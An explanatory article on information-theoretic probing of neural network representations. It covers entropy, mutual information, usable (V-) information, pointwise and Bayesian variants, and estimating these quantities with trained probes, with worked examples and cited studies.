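# Measuring how much task and concept information learned representations carry

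## What it means for a representation to carry information

Each layer of a neural network takes in numbers and computes new ones for the next layer. The vector (an ordered list of numbers) that a layer computes for a given input is the network's *representation*, or *embedding*, of that input at that layer. Researchers study these vectors to find out what a model learns in training, such as whether a model trained only to predict text also learns grammar, or whether the middle layers of an image classifier encode the colour of a bird's wing. In information theory, the information that a representation $Z$ carries about a property of the input is the amount, in bits, by which seeing $Z$ reduces a person's uncertainty about that property.

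The property may be a *task label*, written $Y$, which is the output that developers train or test the model to predict. It may also be a *concept label*, written $C$, which is a property of the input that people have a name for, whether or not anyone trained the model on it. In an example from the survey *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a model reads a text and outputs its sentiment, the task label, and a researcher asks whether the model's intermediate vectors also reveal each word's part of speech, a concept label. A word's part of speech can depend on its context. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, and *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) points out that only the context in "love is blind" shows it to be a noun.

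For images, a common example is the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset (CUB), which has 11,788 photographs of 200 species, annotated for 312 visual attributes such as "has red wing". The species is the task label and each attribute is a concept label. Concept labels are only somebody's record of the concept. One crowd worker annotated each photograph, and later researchers replaced those judgements with a majority vote per species, so that every photograph of a species has the same attribute labels. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two versions agree on only about 82% of image–attribute pairs. "Information about wing colour" therefore always means information about one particular set of labels, and a different set can give a different number.

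Researchers usually measure the information in a representation with a *probe*, a classifier that predicts a label from the representation. They run the trained network over labelled inputs, store the resulting vectors, train the probe on some of them and test it on the rest. The representation is called *frozen* because the network's weights stay fixed, so training the probe cannot change what is being measured. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a model. Their probe, which is about the simplest possible, computes a weighted sum of the vector's entries for each label and uses a softmax function to turn the sums into probabilities. These probabilities show how much doubt remains about the label, which a predicted label alone does not.

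### Entropy, mutual information and a limit on processing

The definitions go back to Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). An event of probability $p$ yields $\log_2(1/p)$ bits when it happens, so rare events yield more. As Scarlett (2025), in the lecture notes *CS5275 Lecture 8*, explains, the logarithm makes the amounts from independent events add up. *Entropy* is the average of this quantity over all values of a label:

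$$H(C) = \sum_{c} p(c)\,\log_2 \frac{1}{p(c)}$$

The entropy of a label measures how uncertain someone is about it before seeing anything. A yes/no label with even odds has an entropy of 1 bit. A label with $K$ equally likely values has $\log_2 K$ bits, the maximum for $K$ values, so 200 equally common bird species would have an entropy of 7.64 bits. Uneven frequencies lower the entropy. Pimentel and colleagues used 16 part-of-speech tags for English, which have a maximum entropy of 4 bits, and the entropy in their data was 3.61 bits.

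*Conditional entropy* is the uncertainty that remains, on average, after seeing the representation:

$$H(C \mid Z) = \sum_{z} p(z)\, H(C \mid Z = z)$$

Here $H(C \mid Z=z)$ is the entropy of the label among inputs whose representation is $z$. Observing a particular $z$ can increase uncertainty about the label, but the average uncertainty over all inputs never increases. For example, suppose one photograph in a hundred shows a red wing. Before observing the representation, the entropy is only 0.08 bits because the answer is almost certainly no. A blurred, reddish photograph might give a vector for which the odds are even, which raises the entropy for that photograph to one bit.

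*Mutual information* is the difference between the two:

$$I(Z;C) = H(C) - H(C \mid Z)$$

This quantity is the most direct meaning of "how much information the representation carries about the concept." It is zero exactly when the representation and the label are statistically independent, and it cannot exceed $H(C)$. It is also symmetric, so knowing the label reduces uncertainty about the representation by as many bits as knowing the representation reduces uncertainty about the label. Everything above also applies to a task label $Y$ in place of $C$.

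Often a researcher already knows something and wants to know what the representation adds. *Conditional mutual information* measures that. For someone who knows the concept label and wants the task label, it is

$$I(Z;Y \mid C) = H(Y \mid C) - H(Y \mid Z, C)$$

In the bird example, the conditional mutual information is the information the vector provides about the species beyond what the wing colour provides. It can be larger than the unconditional mutual information. If two fair coins are tossed and $Y$ records whether they match, either coin alone carries 0 bits about $Y$, but once one coin is known, the other carries 1 bit.

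The last piece of theory is the *data-processing inequality*. Let $X$ be the input, and let $Z$ depend on the label only through $X$, as it does when a network computes $Z$ from $X$ and nothing else. Then

$$I(Z;Y) \le I(X;Y)$$

The proof takes two steps. Knowing both $X$ and $Z$ cannot leave more uncertainty about $Y$, on average, than knowing $Z$ alone, so $H(Y \mid Z) \ge H(Y \mid X, Z)$. Once $X$ is known, $Z$ adds no information about $Y$, so $H(Y \mid X, Z) = H(Y \mid X)$. Subtracting both sides of $H(Y \mid Z) \ge H(Y \mid X)$ from $H(Y)$ gives $I(Z; Y) \le I(X; Y)$. Processing can lose or preserve information about a label, and the two sides are equal when $Z$ keeps all the information $X$ carries about $Y$.

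### A worked example

Take a yes/no concept that is present in exactly half of the inputs, so $H(C) = 1$ bit. Suppose the representation points to the right answer 90% of the time, with errors equally likely in either direction. Someone who reads "yes" from the vector should then put 0.9 on yes and 0.1 on no, and the reverse for "no". The uncertainty left is the same in both cases:

$$H(C \mid Z) = 0.9 \log_2 \frac{1}{0.9} + 0.1 \log_2 \frac{1}{0.1} = 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 \text{ bits}$$

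The representation therefore carries $1 - 0.469 = 0.531$ bits about the concept.

The share of digits received correctly overstates how much information a noisy binary signal carries. Shannon gave the example of a line that transmits 1,000 binary digits per second and garbles one in a hundred. Subtracting the errors would give 990 bits per second, but the line carries only 919, because the receiver's uncertainty about which digits are wrong removes 0.081 bits per digit. The same subtraction would give 500 bits per second for a line that delivers pure noise and carries no information, since half of its digits are right by chance.

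Shannon also gave the remaining uncertainty a practical meaning. Suppose someone who sees both the true labels and the answers read from the representation wants to send just enough information to correct the mistakes. Over a long run of inputs, this takes about 0.469 bits per input. Sending the labels from scratch would take 1 bit per input, so the representation already supplied the other 0.531 bits.

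For a balanced yes/no label with even errors, the conversion from accuracy to bits is fixed:

| Share of answers right | Uncertainty left (bits) | Information carried (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 60% | 0.971 | 0.029 |
| 75% | 0.811 | 0.189 |
| 90% | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| 99% | 0.081 | 0.919 |
| 100% | 0.000 | 1.000 |

### Why report bits as well as accuracy

That table holds only under its assumptions, which real labels seldom meet. The red wing, for example, appears in one photograph in a hundred, so a probe that always predicts "no" is right 99% of the time without extracting any information, whereas 99% accuracy on the balanced label meant 0.919 bits. Accuracy is also hard to compare between labels with different numbers of classes, since 50% is no better than chance on a balanced yes/no question but impressive on 200 species.

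Bits put such cases on one scale. Pimentel and colleagues probed the multilingual version of BERT, a language model from 2018, for two kinds of English grammatical label. For part of speech, 0.23 of the 3.61 bits remained after seeing the vector, so the representation carried about 3.38. For dependency labels, which name a word's grammatical relation to another word (subject, object and so on), 0.45 of 4.48 bits remained after seeing both words' vectors, so those carried about 4.03. BERT's vectors thus held more bits about dependency labels but a smaller share of what there was to know, 90% against 94%. (The remainders come from trained probes, whose cross-entropy tends to overstate them, so the true amounts carried may be somewhat higher.)

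Bits also make it easier to subtract a baseline. When two representations are tested on the same label, $H(C)$ cancels, and the difference is the extra uncertainty that one of them removes. The same experiment included fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. It left 0.39 bits of uncertainty about English part of speech, 0.16 bits more than BERT's context-sensitive vectors did. Differences in accuracy are harder to interpret. On the balanced yes/no label, going from 50% to 51% accuracy adds about 0.0003 bits, while going from 98% to 99% adds about 0.06, some two hundred times as much.

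Accuracy also ignores partial knowledge. Suppose a second representation determines the balanced concept for 80% of inputs and gives no information about it for the other 20%. A person who guesses on those gets half of them right, for 90% accuracy overall, the same as in the worked example. But the remaining uncertainty is now 0.2 bits, so the representation carries 0.8 bits instead of 0.531. It carries more because the errors occur only on inputs where the reader knows to be unsure. The effect can be larger with more classes. A vector that narrows 16 equally likely species to two carries 3 of the 4 bits available, but the best guess from it is still wrong half the time.

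Accuracy is still useful because it is easy to understand and is the right measure for someone who only cares how often a classifier will be correct.

### From classifier probes to mutual information

Researchers trained classifiers to study representations before there was a theory behind the practice. According to Belinkov, the first such studies were perhaps two from 2015, by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, which trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. In 2016, Alain and Bengio applied the idea to image networks and named the classifiers probes. They began by considering how information, in Shannon's sense, passes from one layer to the next, but in many of their experiments they reported classification error, arguing that it is often the number that matters most.

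Belinkov's doctoral thesis (2018) connects probe training to mutual information. Training a probe minimises its cross-entropy, the average number of bits needed to encode the true labels using its predicted probabilities. The entropy of the labels is fixed, and the cross-entropy stands in for their conditional entropy given the representation, so lowering it amounts to trying to maximise the mutual information between the representation and the labels. Strictly, though, a frozen representation's mutual information with the labels is also fixed, and training the probe improves only the estimate of it.

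In 2020, Pimentel and colleagues proposed that probing is the estimation of mutual information, and that researchers should judge probes by how well they estimate it. This went against a common preference for simple probes. Probe accuracy also often failed to separate a pretrained model's representations clearly from those of a randomly initialised one, so Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring the effort a probe needs as well as its final score.

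*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) still describes probing in terms of mutual information, and *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, treats the score of a logistic-regression probe as an approximation to it. The approximation is loose because the score is a ranking measure (AUC) with no fixed conversion into bits. Many current papers report accuracy, including *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), which probes for grammatical labels. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) reports results in bits. Across 27 two-valued concepts, the smallest model in its comparison, with 70 million parameters, typically left 0.1 to 0.3 bits of uncertainty, and models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters mostly left less than 0.15. If the two values are equally common and equally likely to be misclassified, 0.15 bits corresponds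 to about 98% accuracy.

### The decisions behind a measurement

The worked example gave its probabilities in advance. With a real network nobody knows them, and anyone who wants a figure in bits has to decide four things:

1. Which quantity to measure. Mutual information counts everything in the vector, however hard to extract. *Usable information* counts only what a given class of predictors, such as linear classifiers, can get out.
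2. Which estimator to use. A trained probe is the common choice, but there are methods that do without one, and each kind has its own errors.
3. Which baseline to set. Belinkov imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. The answer depends on what the label's frequencies, the word alone or an untrained network would have given.
4. Which comparison to make. The same number can serve to compare layers of one model, stages of its training or different models, and each comparison requires different things to be held constant.

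## Choosing between total and usable information

For a large class of networks, mutual information is provably the same at every layer, so it cannot be used to tell the layers apart.

### Why the vectors hold as much as the sentence

In 2020, Pimentel and colleagues argued that BERT's vectors for a sentence carry exactly as much information about any linguistic label as the sentence itself. BERT computes each word's vector from the whole sentence, so researchers call these vectors *contextual embeddings*. Write $X$ for the sentence, $Z$ for the full sequence of its vectors and $C$ for the label. The argument has three steps:

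1. No two sentences produce the same vectors. There are only countably many sentences but uncountably many real-valued vectors, so an exact coincidence has a vanishingly small chance of happening.
2. The map from sentences to vectors therefore has an inverse, $g$. Someone with unlimited computing power could recover $X$ from $Z$.
3. The data-processing inequality applies in both directions, first to the network and then to its inverse:

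$$I(X;C) \ge I(Z;C) \ge I(g(Z);C) = I(X;C)$$

The two ends are equal, so the middle term must equal them too. The proof does not depend on what BERT learned in training, so a randomly initialised network that gives each sentence a distinct representation carries as many bits about grammar as a trained one. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that a perfect probe would show how far a sentence determines its labels, which is a fact about language, and would show nothing about the representation.

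If each of BERT's vectors is unique, it identifies its word, so it must carry at least as much information about part of speech as fastText's vector, which depends only on the word. Yet in their measurements for Turkish, the probe left 0.36 bits of uncertainty about part of speech with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. The probe, trained on about 38,000 words, had not learned to extract all the information in BERT's vectors.

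### How far the assumptions hold

The argument depends mostly on its first step. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved a version of this step for decoder-only transformers, the left-to-right architecture of GPT-2 and Llama. For any two different prompts, they considered the squared distance between the vectors at the last tokens (tokens are the words or word fragments that a model reads). This distance is a smooth function of the network's weights, of a kind that is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. They showed that it isn't zero everywhere by constructing one setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different vectors. Random initial weights therefore also give them different vectors with probability one, and the paper shows that gradient descent preserves this. Exceptions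 have to be designed deliberately, for example by giving two tokens identical input vectors.

That proof treats vectors as exact real numbers, and Pimentel and colleagues also ignore rounding. With finite precision, each prompt can have a unique vector only up to some prompt length. A vector in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries, so at 16 bits per entry it can take at most $2^{65{,}536}$ values. The model's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, or about 17 bits per token. There are therefore more possible prompts of 3,900 tokens than possible vectors, so some of these prompts must share a vector. The full sequence of vectors avoids this problem because it grows with the prompt.

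In practice such collisions seem to be extremely rare. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collision in any model or layer. They also found none among the 343 billion pairs per model that they got by appending every token in the vocabulary to the ten prompts with the closest vectors, or after rounding the weights of several models to 4 or 8 bits. A rare collision would remove information about the label only if the sentences involved had different labels.

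The choice of which vectors to probe matters more. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains that in a left-to-right model, the vector at each position depends only on the text up to and including that position. A probe on one vector can therefore extract at most what that text reveals. For example, "love" has the same vector in "love is blind" and "love them all", so the vector carries no information about which sentence it came from. BERT reads in both directions, so the argument extends to its single vectors, provided that no two positions in any two sentences share one.

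Researchers also often average a sentence's vectors into one, which is called *pooling*. With fastText's vectors, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have the same average, which loses the information about who bit whom. Contextual vectors change with word order, so their averages will usually differ, but Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem covers the last token's vector, not an average. They leave extending the theorem to image transformers as an open problem.

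Even when an inverse exists, computing it takes work. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote an algorithm that recovers a prompt one token at a time, trying candidates until one reproduces the observed vector at that position. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens, it recovered every token from GPT-2's vectors in 28 seconds on average, while trying candidates in random order took over an hour. The algorithm needs the model itself and the vectors at every position, and they left efficient recovery from the last vector alone to future work. A linear probe does no such search, so the mutual information does little to predict what the probe will find.

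### Information for a limited reader

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) redefines information relative to a *predictive family* $\mathcal{V}$, the set of predictors that the reader may use. Each predictor $f$ takes either a representation $z$ or a blank input $\varnothing$ and returns a probability for every label. The family must also satisfy *optional ignorance*, meaning that if some predictor in it ever returns the probabilities $P$, the family also contains a predictor that returns $P$ for every input, including the blank. Linear classifiers meet this condition because setting their weights to zero makes their output constant.

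The *V-entropy* of a label is the lowest average cost, in bits, that the family can achieve or approach when it predicts the label without the representation. The conditional V-entropy is the same with the representation:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(C) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[\varnothing](C)\big] \qquad H_{\mathcal{V}}(C \mid Z) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[Z](C)\big]$$

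Usable information, or *V-information*, is the difference:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \to C) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(C) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(C \mid Z)$$

Usable information is never negative, because optional ignorance lets a predictor ignore an unhelpful representation and make the best constant prediction instead. It is zero if the representation and the label are independent. Enlarging the family of predictors never raises the label's predictive entropy, with or without the representation.

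Mutual information is usable information when the family contains every possible predictor. It is also an upper limit on usable information for smaller families, but only if their constant predictions include the label's true frequencies. In the earlier example, the representation gets a balanced yes/no label right 90% of the time. If the family can predict only 90/10 or 10/90, its lowest average log loss is 1.737 bits without the representation and 0.469 bits with it. Usable information is therefore 1.268 bits, although the mutual information is only 0.531 bits. An ordinary probe with an adjustable constant term avoids this problem because it can predict the true frequencies.

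The $R^2$ of linear regression, the share of a numerical label's variance that a linear prediction explains, is another special case. Here the family's predictions are bell curves with a fixed variance of ½, centred on a linear function of $Z$. The log loss of a prediction, in natural-log units, is then its squared error plus a constant. The constant cancels in the subtraction, which leaves the variance that the regression explains, or $R^2$ times the label's total variance. *When Does Text Inform?* (2026) uses this version to measure what text adds to a time-series forecast. It compares a linear regression on the time series alone with one that also gets the text's embedding, and reports the rise in $R^2$.

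### The exclusive-or example

An example shows how much total and usable information can differ. Suppose a representation consists of two independent fair bits, $Z = (b_1, b_2)$, and the label $C$ is their exclusive-or, so $C = 1$ if the bits differ and $C = 0$ if they match. As with the two coins earlier, both bits together determine the label, so the mutual information between $Z$ and $C$ is 1 bit, the label's full entropy.

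Now restrict the reader to linear probes, which compute a score $a + w_1 b_1 + w_2 b_2$ and turn it into a probability with the logistic function. Predicting a label then costs $\varphi(u) = \log_2(1 + e^{u})$ bits, where $u$ is the score if the label is 0 and minus the score if it is 1. Averaged over the four equally likely inputs, the cost is

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\big[\varphi(a) + \varphi(-a-w_1) + \varphi(-a-w_2) + \varphi(a+w_1+w_2)\big]$$

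The four arguments add up to zero whatever the weights are. Since $\varphi$ is convex (it curves upwards), its average over the four arguments is at least its value at their average, $\varphi(0) = 1$ bit. No linear probe can achieve a lower average loss than the 1 bit it would have without the representation, so usable information is exactly 0.

If the network's next layer adds a third entry, the product $b_1 b_2$, the label becomes linear in the three entries, because it equals $b_1 + b_2 - 2b_1b_2$. A linear probe with large enough weights can now bring its loss arbitrarily close to zero, so usable information rises to 1 bit while mutual information stays the same.

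Even here, the word "linear" is ambiguous. A linear *threshold* that answers "differ" whenever at least one bit is 1 is right for three of the four inputs. Someone who saw only these answers and assigned the right probabilities to each would gain 0.311 bits. But turning a score into a hard answer and then into new probabilities is a non-linear step that logistic probes do not include. Anyone reporting a figure for usable information should fully describe the family, including how it produces probabilities.

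### Computation can create usable information

Xu and colleagues illustrate the same effect with encryption. An encrypted message and its plain text have the same mutual information with any label, such as the topic, because unlimited computation could turn either into the other. But for a family of ordinary language-processing models, the encrypted message has almost no usable information, while the plain text has plenty. Decryption therefore increases usable information, and Xu and colleagues argue that a network does something similar when it turns raw pixels into features that a simple classifier can use.

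They describe this as a violation of the data-processing inequality. The inequality remains true, but it is a theorem about mutual information, and usable information has no such rule. Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024), in *Data Checklist*, say more carefully that processing creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable. This is the main attraction of usable information for anyone comparing layers. A later layer can never have more mutual information with a label than an earlier layer from which the network computed it, but it can have more usable information, and often does when measured with probes.

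Unlike mutual information, usable information also depends on which variable is used to predict the other, which is why its notation has an arrow. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from their product is believed to be infeasible for ordinary computers. For a family limited to fast algorithms, the primes therefore carry far more usable information about the product than the product does about the primes.

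### Estimating it from a finite sample

Nobody can average over every possible input, so researchers estimate usable information from a sample $D$ of $|D|$ labelled examples. Xu and colleagues proved a limit on the error. If the logarithm of every probability that the family assigns lies between $-B$ and $B$, then with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$,

$$\big| I_{\mathcal{V}} - \hat{I}_{\mathcal{V}} \big| \le 4\,\mathfrak{R}_{|D|}(\mathcal{G}_{\mathcal{V}}) + 2B\sqrt{\frac{2 \log(1/\delta)}{|D|}}$$

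Here $\hat{I}_{\mathcal{V}}$ is the estimate, computed with the predictors that best fit the sample. $\mathcal{G}_{\mathcal{V}}$ is the set of the family's log-probabilities, viewed as functions of an input and its label. Their *Rademacher complexity*, $\mathfrak{R}$, measures how well they can match random plus and minus signs attached to the sample. A flexible family fits such noise well, so its estimate is less reliable. The complexity term typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. The second term accounts for chance variation in the sample, and it grows with $B$ because a confident wrong prediction can change the average a lot.

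The guarantee is loose at ordinary sample sizes. With 10,000 examples, $B = 5$ and 95% confidence, the second term alone is about 0.39 bits, and halving it takes four times as much data. The guarantee also assumes that the researcher finds the best predictor in the family, but training a large neural network may not find it. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026) acknowledges this but assumes that training came close enough.

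Even a perfect estimate of usable information describes the best predictor in the family, which may not be the one in use. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) gives an example of two systems whose inputs each carry 1 bit of usable information for the same family, although one system is always right and the other is wrong half the time.

### Usable information for a single input

An average can hide large differences between inputs. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, introduced a version for individual examples, *pointwise V-information*. For a representation $z$ with label $c$, it is

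$$\text{PVI}(z \to c) = \log_2 g'[z](c) - \log_2 g[\varnothing](c)$$

where $g'$ is the family's best predictor with the representation and $g$ is its best predictor without. In practice, a researcher trains one model on the real inputs and another on blank ones, then compares the probabilities that they give to the correct label of each held-out example. Usable information is the average of these values.

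In the 90% example, the blank-input model gives each answer a probability of 0.5. When the representation indicates the correct label, that label gets a probability of 0.9, and the pointwise value is $\log_2(0.9/0.5) = 0.85$ bits. When it indicates the wrong label, the correct one gets 0.1, and the value is −2.32 bits. The average, weighted by how often each case occurs, is 0.531 bits. Individual values can therefore be negative, even though the average for the best predictors is never below zero.

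Ethayarajh and colleagues used the measure to look for faulty labels. "Cynthia chewed." had one of the lowest values for a fine-tuned BERT, −3.5 bits, in CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. The dataset labels it ungrammatical, which many readers would dispute. They found that some of the lowest-scoring examples were mislabelled, though a low score can also mean that an example is hard. Scores from different models had correlations above 0.80 on SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, but only 0.40 to 0.65 on CoLA.

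A pointwise value also depends on the rest of the data. The comment "That was great!" can have different values in a set of restaurant reviews and a set of film reviews, because the best predictor differs. For the same reason, measuring the usable information in a subset requires training new predictors on that subset alone, rather than averaging the pointwise values its examples have in the full dataset.

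### Limiting the data instead of the predictor

Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, objected that restricting probes to linear ones "seems arbitrary". They preferred to limit how much the reader has learned about the task. Their reader is a Bayesian agent, which starts with prior beliefs about how representations relate to labels and updates them on a dataset $d_N$ of $N$ examples. *Bayesian mutual information* is the improvement in its predictions when it sees the representation:

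$$I_\theta(Z \to C \mid d_N) = H_\theta(C \mid d_N) - H_\theta(C \mid Z, d_N)$$

Each term on the right is the agent's cross-entropy on labels drawn from the true distribution. The difference can be negative because the agent's predictions may be poor. Suppose a representation is a single fair bit, unrelated to a balanced yes/no label, but the agent initially believes that the two match two-thirds of the time. The agent's cross-entropy is 1 bit per label without the representation and 1.085 bits with it, so its Bayesian mutual information is −0.085 bits, although the mutual information is zero.

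The data-processing inequality fails here as well, because processing can put information into a form that the agent learns to use from fewer examples. As the dataset grows, Bayesian mutual information approaches ordinary mutual information if the agent's possible beliefs include the truth. Otherwise it approaches the V-information of the predictors that the agent can represent. What matters is how fast it gets there. (Description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels, also rewards representations from which a probe learns quickly.)

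Pimentel and Cotterell trained probes on anything from a single example to a full corpus in English, Basque, Marathi and Turkish. They compared fastText vectors with a set of random vectors, one per word. Both kinds of vector identify only the word, so they have the same mutual information with part of speech, but the probes needed far more data to extract that information from the random vectors. When examples were scarce for labelling grammatical relations in English, the measured information was negative for vectors from BERT and similar models because the probes overfitted, while fastText's smaller vectors already helped.

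This approach still requires choices, because the curve depends on the agent's prior and the kind of probe. The experiments also used ordinary training that penalises large weights instead of full Bayesian updating. But unlike V-information, the curve shows how much a person with 500 labelled examples could get from a representation, which is useful in practice.

### Is the choice of family arbitrary?

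The objection that the choice of probe family is arbitrary has some force, because one researcher using linear probes and another using deep networks can correctly report different amounts of information in the same vectors. The best reply is that the family should match the person or system that will use the representation. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2022) proposes that, when studying a network's own components, a probe should have the same architecture as the component that receives the vectors. A linear probe suits the last hidden layer of most classifiers because the output layer that receives its vectors is also linear.

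They applied the rule to attention heads, the components of a transformer that combine information from different words. Their probe had the form of a single head and predicted a sentence's syntax tree, which shows which words depend on which. They estimated the total information about the tree at 31.2 bits per English sentence. The probe extracted 28.0 bits from the best layer of BERT and 25.5 bits from the best layer of RoBERTa, a related model. A more restricted probe, similar to those in earlier studies, extracted at most 23 bits, so those studies had probably underestimated what an attention head could use. None of BERT's actual heads computed anything that closely resembled a syntax tree, so matching the family to a component shows only what the component could extract.

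*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) narrows the choice of probe family without specifying a particular reader. Two models can give identical outputs on every input even though the final-layer vectors of one are a stretched, rotated or shifted version of the other's. The output layer can undo such a change, so a good family of probes should be able to undo it too. Linear classifiers with a constant term meet this requirement, as do polynomials of any fixed degree. Probes that can read only one neuron fail, because a rotation can spread that neuron's value over many others. The requirement rules out some families but leaves the degree of the polynomial open.

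Sometimes the reader is outside the network. Frey and Ethayarajh measured how much the text of over six million product listings on the marketplace Etsy reveals about whether an AI agent would select the product. For a fine-tuned language model, usable information rose by 0.143 bits after the release of ChatGPT, while a study with human readers found little or no change. Neither choice of reader is wrong, since the two results concern different questions about the same listings.

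### Counting the cost of finding the predictor

A more recent criticism is that V-information limits what the reader can compute but ignores how hard it is to find the right predictor. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that finding the best predictor in a family may take unlimited data or computing power. For example, a family of networks large enough to run a decryption algorithm includes one with the secret key built into its weights. The encrypted messages therefore have high usable information for that family, even though no feasible amount of training would find that network.

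Their alternative considers every program $P$ that runs within a time limit $T$ and picks the one that minimises its own length plus the expected cost of encoding the data with it:

$$P^* = \arg\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_T} \big\{ |P| + \mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P(X)] \big\}$$

The first part, the length of the chosen program, is the *epiplexity*, which measures the structure that the observer can learn. The second part, computed with that program, is the *time-bounded entropy*, which measures what still looks random to this observer. For example, a standard pseudorandom generator stretches a short secret seed into a long string. The string has no more Shannon entropy than the seed, but its time-bounded entropy is nearly its full length, and its epiplexity is close to zero. In practice, Finzi and colleagues estimate both quantities from the training of neural networks, with a budget that covers both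 training and prediction.

Epiplexity measures how much structure a model can learn from a dataset, whatever the task, so it does not replace usable information for studying representations. It has a version for predicting a label from an input, and the time-bounded entropy in that version could in principle replace conditional V-entropy. So far, though, Finzi and colleagues have mainly used their measures to compare kinds of training data, such as text and images.

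### Which quantity for which question

| Question | Quantity | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Could anyone, with any amount of computing power, recover the label? | Mutual information | Which vectors: one token, all tokens or an average |
| How much could a given component or classifier extract? | V-information | The predictive family |
| Which inputs does the representation help with? | Pointwise V-information | The family and the dataset |
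| How much could someone learn to extract from a few examples? | Bayesian mutual information | The prior, the probe and the number of examples |

Mutual information is the right choice for privacy. The recovery experiments of Nikolaou and colleagues show that a company that stores a language model's vectors in place of its users' messages has not deleted the messages, but a weak linear probe would wrongly suggest that it had. V-information is usually the better choice for comparing layers or models.

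It can help to estimate both and take the difference. *Understanding Rate-Distortion Performance in Distributed Transformer Inference* (2026) defines the *V-entropy gap* as $H_{\mathcal{V}}(C \mid Z) - H(C \mid Z)$, the uncertainty that remains only because the family is limited. For a family that can match the label's frequencies, the gap equals total minus usable information. In the syntax experiment of Pimentel and colleagues, the gap was about 3.2 bits for BERT's best layer.

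The gap also helps to explain poor predictions. *From Source Reconstruction to Predictive State Preservation* (2026), a paper on communication between AI systems, separates three causes, each with its own remedy. If the information never arrived, the system needs a better representation. If the information arrived in a form that the predictors cannot use, the system needs a richer family of predictors. If the family contains a good predictor but training did not find it, the system needs better training.

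## Estimating information with a trained probe

Total and usable information are both the entropy of the label minus the entropy that remains after seeing the representation. The label entropy is easy to estimate by counting. The remaining entropy is hard to estimate because a vector with thousands of entries almost never occurs twice in a sample, so we can't count how often each label goes with it. A trained probe's cross-entropy on new inputs is, on average, at least as large as the true remaining entropy, so subtracting this cross-entropy from the label entropy gives a lower bound on the information.

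### The procedure

1. Run the labelled inputs through the frozen network and store the vector from the chosen layer and position.
2. Split the examples into training, validation and test sets, keeping related examples in the same set.
3. Estimate the label entropy from the label frequencies.
4. Train several probes on the training set to minimise log loss, which is the average of $\log_2 1/q(c \mid z)$, where $q(c \mid z)$ is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label.
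5. Keep the probe with the lowest cross-entropy on the validation set.
6. Measure that probe's cross-entropy on the test set.
7. Subtract the result from the label entropy.

Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 neural-network probes for each estimate, with randomly chosen depths, widths and other settings. They kept the probe with the best validation score and reported its test cross-entropy. With little data, researchers often use cross-validation instead. They divide the examples into, say, five folds, train a probe on four and test it on the fifth, and repeat until they have tested on every fold.

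It is easy to split data into training and test sets incorrectly. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes vectors that Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B computed while reasoning through questions in writing. Vectors from the same chain of reasoning are strongly correlated, so a random split would put vectors very similar to the training vectors into the test set. The study therefore keeps all vectors from the same question in the same fold.

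Some labels are lists, such as the 312 attributes of a bird photograph, and have too many possible values for a single classifier. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) predicts the items one at a time, each from the vector and the true values of the earlier items, and adds up the cross-entropies. Predicting each item from the vector alone also gives a valid bound, but usually a looser one.

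### Why the estimate is a lower bound

Let $p(c \mid z)$ be the true probability of label $c$ given the vector $z$. Multiplying and dividing by $p$ inside the logarithm splits the probe's expected cross-entropy into two parts:

$$\text{CE}(q) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{q(C \mid Z)}\right] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{p(C \mid Z)}\right]}_{H(C \mid Z)} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{p(C \mid Z)}{q(C \mid Z)}\right]}_{D(p \,\|\, q)}$$

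The second part is the expected *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the average number of extra bits that the probe's probabilities cost compared with the true ones. It is never negative, because $\log_2 x \le (x-1)/\ln 2$ and the average of $q/p$ under the true distribution is at most 1. The true conditional entropy is therefore the probe's cross-entropy minus this divergence, and

$$I(Z;C) = H(C) - \text{CE}(q) + D(p \,\|\, q) \;\ge\; H(C) - \text{CE}(q)$$

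This is the *Barber–Agakov bound*. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) notes in its proof that the two sides are equal only if the probe's probabilities match the true ones almost everywhere. A probe that always picks the most likely label can still give a loose bound if its probabilities are wrong.

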